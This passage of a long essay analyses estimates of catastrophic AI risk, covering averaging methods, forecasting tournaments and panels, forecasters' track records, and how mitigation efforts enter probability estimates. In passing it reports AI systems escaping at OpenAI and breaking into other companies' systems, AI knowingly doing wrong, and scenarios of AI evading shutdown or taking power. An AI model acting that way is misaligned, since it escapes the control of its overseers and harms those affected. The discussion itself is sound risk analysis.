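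This doesn't pull down the average. Imagine 100 possible worlds, of which 90 have a 1% risk of catastrophe and ten have an 80% risk. Most of these worlds are safe, and the one in the middle has a risk of 1%. But if we don't know which world is ours, our probability of catastrophe is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.9%.

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying the values and taking a root. In the imaginary example, the same method gives 1.8%. That figure describes a typical world, but a bookmaker who used it to set odds would lose money, because about nine of the 100 worlds would end in catastrophe. The ordinary average of Bates's 5,000 simulations was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. Anyone who accepts the model should use the ordinary average as their P(doom).

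Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. Averages can mislead there because the question is whether any aliens exist at all. If a coin toss decided whether the universe held ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none. This problem doesn't carry over to AI, where the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and the average risk is that likelihood.

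The spread is still useful for deciding what to do. In the imaginary example, someone who learned that our world is not one of the 90 safe ones should raise their estimate from 8.9% to 80%. Bates therefore recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, and thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

Bates admits that the method is very fragile if answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half of the respondents had answered 90% to every question and the other half 30%. Averaging each person's overall estimate would give 27%, but mixing their answers at random would give an average of 5%, which is the same error as in the earlier table. Bates found some correlation in the survey, but not enough to change the conclusion that low-risk worlds were more common. A few very low answers also have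 a large effect on the headline figure. Removing the extremes, as a reader suggested, raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. A handful of very hopeful respondents could therefore have made the headline figure much less worrying.

### Which of Robins's cuts were evidence

Models like these often produce an answer that their maker doesn't believe. After a debate with Liron Shapira, the blogger Liam Robins gave a probability to each of the eleven claims on Shapira's list, any of which might save humanity if true. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), he gave 15% to human-level AI not arriving by 2040, for example, and 20% to people managing to align a superintelligence. The model produced a 30.63% chance of doom, which he later corrected to about 37.5%.

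Robins then multiplied the result by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments were not behaving as if they were in danger. Together, these factors cut the estimate by 91%, to 2.76% at first and 3.38% after the correction. Before he started, he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5%. He warned readers about confirmation bias but promised that he had not set out to confirm his opinion. A year later, he wrote that he had made the cuts after the model's figure seemed far too high to him.

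An implausible result is a good reason to check a calculation, and it may mean that the model has left out something the person knows. But the factors were supposed to represent evidence, and the strength of evidence doesn't depend on the model's estimate. If the model had given 3%, the same factors would have cut it to 0.27%, and Robins would have had to decide whether he believed that. One commenter guessed that he might have chosen different factors if his analysis had produced a different estimate.

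He also applied his three factors incorrectly, by multiplying the probability by them instead of the odds. He called them Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6. Multiplying those odds by 0.09, the product of his factors, gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. His method would have reduced even a certainty of doom to 9%.

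The failed prophecies were weak evidence, since only survivors can look back on them. Robins later added that many of the prophets knew no relevant science, and he dropped the prophecies from his estimate.

The behaviour of developers and officials is evidence of safety only if they would have behaved differently if AI were dangerous. Robins had argued that they would shut AI down if they thought it would kill their children. But they might fail to notice the danger, or feel unable to stop while their rivals continued. A commenter who worked in government advised him to ignore officials entirely. By 2026 many people at the AI companies were publicly warning of the danger, and Robins called his earlier argument politically naive and dropped that factor as well.

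The superforecasters' opinion was better evidence, though it is unclear how far their skill extends to AI. However, Robins took his figure from a group that the organisers had chosen for its scepticism. The superforecasters' opinion also overlapped with his other two factors, because they know that past prophecies failed and can see what AI companies are doing. Multiplying by all three therefore counted some evidence twice.

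In 2026 Robins published a new estimate of 17.42%. His model now gave 42.22%, partly because AI had progressed so quickly and partly because some AI systems had knowingly done things they admitted were wrong. Of the three adjustments, he kept only the superforecasters, and he replaced the factor of 0.2 with a weighted average:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

Nearly all of the 14-point rise came about because he changed his mind about how to adjust the model's result. With the old factors, the new model would have given 3.8%, less than half a point above his previous estimate. The 0.88% estimate was also for a different event, a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

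Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log odds with the same weights and figures gives about 4.9%. The ordinary average is right if he means that there is a 40% chance that his model has the correct probability and a 60% chance that the superforecasters do. The logarithmic average makes more sense if he thinks both are rough measurements of the same risk, each too high or too low by some factor. He doesn't say which he means, so the same evidence could support either 17% or 5%.

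## What forecasting panels say, and how accurate they have been

Robins gave superforecasters 60% of the weight in his final estimate, and many people who distrust their own judgment also turn to a panel. The weight a panel deserves depends on who is on it, what question they answered and how accurate their earlier forecasts were.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They could earn money for persuading one another, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds.

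*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. General pessimism or optimism would produce this pattern. So would basing all three estimates on one belief about how easily civilisation breaks down, and that belief might be correct.

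Selection probably widened the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

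### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

Critics suggested that the two sides had not argued for long enough or had not understood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mostly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The two sides debated online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

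They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not count.

The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Estimates varied widely within each group. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%.

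Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found little sign of misunderstanding, because each side could state the other's arguments much as the other side did. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics described the worried view, they left out the first point on the worried group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about this point.

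Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and forecast the most promising. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer to the best crux in 2030 would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

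Part of the reason is arithmetic. As in the earlier example of the power-grid attack, an estimate has to account for the chance that it will later be raised, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to it ever reaching 1%. Even someone quite willing to change their mind therefore can't expect to raise their estimate that far.

Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, with medians of 90% and 88% respectively. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half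 the population and widespread misery. The sceptics' low estimate of the risk by 2100 therefore partly reflects their expectation that AI will take longer to displace humans.

The two groups also differed in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the worried group may have argued that way because of the position they were defending.

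Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that beliefs may be affected by "non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and argument, and they cite research on motivated reasoning. They did not measure any such influence, but one result may bear on it. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, with sceptics following superforecasters and the worried group following alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants trusted their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could also be loyalty.

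A commenter on the summary thought the worried side had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history. The commenter argued that a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. That may understate how much a reputation for sobriety matters to a superforecaster. Still, several sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying justified the same policies as a 25% chance. People who had picked a low number to escape a duty, as Gowers feared he might, would be unlikely to make such statements.

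### What a change of wording does

The largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues, produced the 2023 median of 5% cited earlier. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions were nearly identical to those in 2016 and 2022, which makes the rounds easier to compare. But small differences between questions within the 2023 round had large effects on the answers.

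The 5% figure came from a question about AI advances causing the disaster in any way. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The researchers' forecasts of timing also depended on how the question was framed. Their median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation.

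The answer format can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates of extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A reader suggested that people mostly see percentages for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds for things like lotteries. The examples beside the question may also have lowered the estimates. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had an opinion.

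This is another reason to be careful before dismissing a tiny estimate as wishful thinking. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write "1%" on one form and "one in a million" on another, even though their hopes and evidence haven't changed. Readers can't tell from the number alone whether the person meant it as precisely as it looks.

Estimates also depend on how the event is defined. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, divided AI's dangers into 24 kinds. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of over $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

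Organisers can also misreport a question. After the launch of the panel described next, readers found that its report had presented predictions of what panellists would say as direct forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### The 2026 figures

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds. That is far less than the sceptics' 80 hours, but the shorter surveys let the institute question the same people repeatedly.

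Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked for that probability in two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The scenario figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

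| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | Overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Their 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a very similar event, even though AI advanced faster than most people expected in between. This is most likely because the institute asked different experts. The choice of experts can apparently affect the estimate more than four years of news about AI.

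LEAP also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The superforecasters were therefore quite ready to predict harm from AI. Anyone who thinks that hope keeps their extinction estimates low has to explain why it doesn't lower this one. (A defender of that theory could answer that fifty deaths are far easier to face than everyone's.)

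In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the median of forecasts made by four leading AI models. The median probability of an AI catastrophe of the same size was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

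The 6% estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is three times the LEAP experts' 2%, but it is not a fully independent estimate. *AIRO* explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it may find the estimates that people want to check against it. The four models used at launch came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and may share errors.

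The case for taking AIRO seriously depends on how well AI systems now do on ordinary forecasting questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute warns that the margins of error overlap and the ranking may change as more questions resolve. Alexander has doubts about how far this skill extends to conditional questions, such as how dangerous AI would be if progress were rapid.

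### How much of the disagreement is about speed

People who give high estimates often expect faster progress than people who give low ones, and LEAP's figures offer a way to check how much that explains. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and call the probability of rapid progress *w*. The overall risk by 2050 is then

5% × *w* + 1% × (1 − *w*) = 2%,

which gives *w* = 25%. The experts' overall figure is what someone would give if they accepted both scenario figures and thought rapid progress had one chance in four.

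If that person became certain that progress will be rapid, their estimate would rise to 5% and no further. Somebody who says 25% by 2050 must therefore also disagree with the median expert about what happens once very capable AI exists. Moving from 5% to 25% multiplies the odds by about six, and arguments about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028 or 2040 can't settle that part of the disagreement.

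This calculation is only rough. Progress could fall between the two scenarios, and the three rows of the table imply different chances of rapid progress by 2030. The 2030 figures imply 24%, the 2050 figures 25%, and the 2100 figures about 38%. If one consistent person had given all the figures, every row would imply the same chance.

A bigger problem is that medians don't combine as one person's probabilities do. Imagine a panel of three.

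| Panellist | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **5%** | **1%** | **1.5%** |

Each panellist's estimates are consistent, but applying the formula to the medians would suggest that the panel gave rapid progress a 12.5% chance, when its median was 50%. The medians also don't reflect C's estimate, which is seven times either of the others. LEAP's 25% was reconstructed in a similar way, so it may not match what a typical panellist believes. The 5% limit is safer because it comes directly from what the experts said about a rapid world, although many of them will have given higher or lower figures.

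### The record on AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. These included questions on four tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
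| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results probably share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than either group expected. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

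Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so neither was simply hostile to technology. The superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended existing trends.

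Later forecasts were also often too low. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with results. He had argued in March 2025 that AI as capable as humans might well arrive by 2030. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

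The forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040.

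Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, while others were too low or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that a survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 had been "just right" overall by 2023. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described superintelligence arriving within about three years, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace it described, and later revised this to about 75%. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were also somewhat too optimistic,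 since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how quickly it changes the world. A catastrophe would require both highly capable AI and rapid change.

### Whether the record discredits low estimates

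Even if superforecasters were wrong about AI progress, the tournament's data don't directly support the conclusion that they are wrong about extinction. The institute sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and found no significant correlation between accuracy and views on any long-term risk. A reader of the original announcement noticed that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but he conceded that the sample was tiny and that he had reason to like the result.

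Thirty-eight questions, on subjects from hydrogen to bioweapons, are a weak test that could miss a real link between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates. The finding is therefore a reason not to cite accuracy on these questions in support of either side. That includes quoting 0.38% as the view of people with a proven record, because their record covers other kinds of question.

The forecasters' record on the timing of AI progress can still affect the estimate. In 2022, the superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, almost the same as the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for a world of slow progress. The AI experts put it at 12%, close to LEAP's 10% for a world of rapid progress. The match may be a coincidence, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups in the tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments. But someone who held 2%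 because they expected slow progress should now be somewhere between 2% and 10%, depending on how strongly they think recent progress points to the rapid scenario.

The same argument applies to the sceptics of 2023. If their 30% for very bad outcomes were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. If faster progress moved half of it into this century, that would rise to 15%. Their 0.12% for extinction would rise by less, because most of those outcomes fall short of extinction. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later, so evidence that AI is arriving early should raise his estimate of the danger before 2100.

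The forecasting record does not weaken other reasons for a low estimate. Many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places, and that smaller disasters would provoke a strong response. An AI's high score in mathematics is not evidence against either claim.

### Events that were supposed to change minds

In 2023 the sceptics said in advance what would move them. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe was then 0.1%.

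| Event by 2030 | Chance the sceptics gave it | Their estimate if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes two mass-death events, the second larger | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | 1% | 1% |
| AI, acting by itself, sways a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% |
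| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% |

Only the last event has clearly happened, and the sceptics had said that it would barely change their estimate. They had also thought it more likely than the worried group did, who gave it 10%. So a sceptic who kept the same estimate after reading about the Millennium problem was acting as the sceptics had predicted, and it would be unfair to call that motivated reasoning on this evidence alone.

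The summer's escapes at OpenAI come closest to the event in the question about copying and shutdown, which was also the question most likely to bring the two sides together. But for that event to occur, an evaluator must find all three abilities, including success in evading deactivation, and breaking into other companies' systems does not establish that. A sceptic who had given the full event a 1% chance should probably give it a much higher one now. Suppose the sceptic raised that chance to 30%, and still planned to put the risk from AI at 1% if the event happened and about 0.1% if it didn't. Their estimate of the risk today would then be about 0.37%, more than three times what it was.

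Superforecasters have raised their estimates of AI's overall importance. LEAP asked the same people in mid-2025 and in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise. The scale measures how large AI's effects are, whether good or bad, so the change doesn't show that their estimates of catastrophe rose. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts.

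Members of the worried group said they would lower their estimate from 25% to about 6% if at least three of five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, halved their own estimates by 2030. Neither Christiano's warning of September 2026, which Chivers reported, nor Soares's decision not to save for retirement suggests a halved estimate. Unless Christiano or Soares halves his estimate, the other three would all have to halve theirs to meet the condition.

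AI researchers more widely have also become more open about their opinions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour this whether they put the probability of an unfriendly AI at 2% or 20%, so the result doesn't show how likely they think it is.

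## Whether working to prevent the outcome should lower the estimate

Someone who starts working on AI safety, or campaigning to slow AI down, might feel entitled to lower their estimate of the chance of disaster because they are now helping to prevent it. Someone else might refuse to lower theirs in case a smaller number discourages volunteers. Both would be basing the estimate on their plans, which only partly determine how likely a disaster is.

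### Three probabilities

Suppose an unfriendly AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it, and an 8% chance if people do. A person's overall probability also depends on how likely they think the effort is. Write *n* for the probability without the effort, *s* for the probability with it, and *w* for the chance that people make it. Then

*P* = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *n*.

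If the probability of an unfriendly AI is 8% with a serious effort to prevent it and 20% without one, and the chance of such an effort is 40%, the overall probability is 0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 20% = 15.2%. People who agree on all these probabilities could therefore quote different figures. A campaigner might say 20% and an AI company 8%, while a forecaster would say 15.2%.

The gap can be much wider than that. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

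Deciding to help changes the overall probability only by changing *n*, *s* or *w*. If a campaign raises the chance of a serious effort from 40% to 41%, the total falls from 15.2% to 15.08%. Caring more about the outcome doesn't lower the total, except in the rare cases where confidence itself helps. The estimate may also already include a new recruit's help. Anyone who gave the effort a 40% chance last year presumably expected some people to join it, so one of them joining is little reason to raise that figure.

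Preference can still distort the answer through the inputs. A hopeful person who assumes a 70% chance of a serious effort, and a 4% risk if it happens, gets an overall risk of 8.8% without changing the 20% risk if it doesn't. Safety researchers have a motive to think their work is effective, and opponents of regulation have a motive to think it makes no difference.

### What the effort is worth

The formula can also be written as

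*P* = *n* − *w*(*n* − *s*).

The benefit of making the effort more likely to happen depends on *n* − *s*, the amount by which the effort lowers the risk. A person who thinks it would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5% has fifteen times as much reason to support it as one who thinks it would cut the risk from 95% to 94.9%. An estimate of the risk, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show by itself whether the effort is worthwhile.

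Small changes in the probability matter because so many lives are at stake. Gowers's figure is over eight million lives for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. In the opening example, with about 8.2 billion people alive, a person who raised the chance of a serious effort by one in a million would save nearly 1,000 lives in expectation. Their estimate would fall only from 15.2% to 15.199988%, so their work could be very valuable without giving them a reason to feel safer.

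The weak point in such calculations is the estimated change in probability. Gowers says only that a reduction of 0.1 points would be worth having if mathematicians could achieve it. Nobody could measure a change that small, and some safety work might raise the risk, for example by helping companies release dangerous systems sooner.

One way to compare the same effort at different levels of risk is to suppose that it doubles the odds of survival.

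| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.01 | 0.8 million |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 | 370 million |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.4 billion |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 | 390 million |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 41 million |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.005 | 0.4 million |

Someone who puts the probability at 95% should expect almost the same benefit from this effort as someone who puts it at 10%. The benefit becomes small only near 0% or 100%, and even there it is hundreds of thousands of lives. In practice, work that doubled the odds in a fairly safe world might do much less in a very dangerous one, so the top rows probably overstate the benefit.

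### Caplan asks for a number

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan challenged people who feared unfriendly AI, but not other disasters, to explain the difference. Yudkowsky replied with a list of claims and asked which Caplan denied. One was that AI systems might gain capability very rapidly. Yudkowsky added that people might try to prevent this, and might succeed, but "that's not the same as the avenue not existing".

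A reader called ChrisA made this mistake in a comment on the letter. He wasn't too worried about paperclip maximisers, because people had now identified the threat and so wouldn't let it happen. But identifying a threat doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it, or that acting will work. In the example, even if a serious effort were certain, the risk would still be 8%.

Yudkowsky's forecast was conditional. If "we stay on the present track and nothing else changes", he wrote, self-replicating machines would spread out from where the Earth used to be and turn every galaxy they could reach into something worthless. If the forecast turned out wrong, he wrote, people might have begun to treat the problem very differently, or the problem might have been far easier than it looked. The first would mean that effort had lowered the risk, and the second that the risk had been lower all along.

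Caplan answered that, taken literally, a "possibility" of rapid progress exists in every scenario, and asked for "an unconditional probability with a time frame". Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter, but he didn't give one for the catastrophe, and he said nobody had good knowledge of the date. If he had to infer a forecast from his own behaviour, he said, he seemed to be planning for AI to arrive in 8 to 40 years, partly because he could do little in less than eight years and could make new plans after forty. The range therefore reflects when his work would be useful as well as when he expected AI.

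Caplan's request was reasonable, since nobody can score a forecast about "the present track" once people have left it. But a single unconditional number would have hidden Yudkowsky's main point, that the outcome depended on whether people changed course. Yudkowsky could have met both needs by giving one probability for the outcome on the present track and another for people staying on it.

### A response already in the estimate

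In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 6, a figure he repeats in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. It covers every cause, with AI the largest at about 1 in 10. He explains in the book that his estimates already assume a substantial response as the risks grow, and that they would have been much higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the revolver, one of which humanity will probably remove before pulling the trigger. The comparison implies a risk of about 1 in 3 without the response.

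A reader who didn't know that Ord's 1 in 6 already accounts for people's response to the danger might reason that people will surely do something about it and halve the figure to 1 in 12, counting the same response twice. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord offers his numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, so the mistake matters less than it would for a more exact figure.

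Covid-19 provides some evidence of how strongly people respond to danger. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord recalls writing that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. It did so for a few months, but then the response split along national and political lines, and governments afterwards spent disappointingly little on defence against future pandemics. Both are reasons to lower *w*. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two years and the previous record was ten. This is a reason to lower *s*, because an effort may work better than anybody expects.

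Ord also notes that an estimate can fall either because people have reduced the risk or because they have learned that it was always lower than they thought. His estimate of the existential risk from climate change fell partly because people had cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and partly because scientists had learned that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had feared.

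The same fall in P(doom) can justify opposite decisions, depending on its cause. If the estimate drops from 20% to 8% because researchers have found that AI is easier to control than they thought, a government might reasonably spend less on safety. But if the safety spending caused the drop, cutting it could raise the risk back to 20%.

### The same risks with and without mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk under two possible futures. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, once for each future. In "business as usual", organisations and governments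 continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

All 24 risks were lower with mitigation. The probability of catastrophe by 2030 fell most among risks that started high.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
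| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Misalignment is the closest of these risks to unfriendly AI, although the survey's threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction. The experts thought affordable measures would roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment. Even with such measures, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and five risks more than 10%, so they did not expect a sensible response to eliminate the danger.

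Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely the mitigations were, so the survey gives no overall probability. For misalignment, it would lie between 9% and 17%, or at 13% if the two futures are equally likely. They also didn't ask which measures would work. They kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Estimates for the biggest risks may have fallen most because experts thought those risks easier to reduce, because work on them had already begun, or because the estimates started higher.

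The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a press release about the survey, describes the first future as what happens "if no action is taken to reduce risk". This changes the baseline, because business as usual includes the work AI companies already do to test their systems and try to align them. A reader who relied on the press release might lower the 17% to account for safety work that the experts had already considered.

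### When effort follows danger

Comparing futures with and without an effort can mislead even when every probability is correct. Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether a bad economy in 2027 is more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 US elections. The answer might well be yes, because a bad economy in 2026 would turn voters against the Republicans and could easily last into the next year. That conditional forecast would be accurate, but it wouldn't mean that electing Democrats harms the economy. A causal forecast has to estimate what the election result would change if everything else were the same.

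Governments are more likely to act on AI if it looks dangerous. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control, and a serious effort halves the risk in either case.

| | Chance of a serious effort | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| AI is easy to control | 20% | 4% | 2% |

If we learn that governments have made the effort, AI is probably hard to control, and the risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. If we learn that they haven't, AI is probably easy to control, and the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. The effort seems to go with higher risk, even though it halves the risk whether AI is hard or easy to control. To measure its effect, we have to keep the chance that AI is hard to control at 50% in both calculations. The risk is then 22% if governments never make the effort and 11% if they always do.

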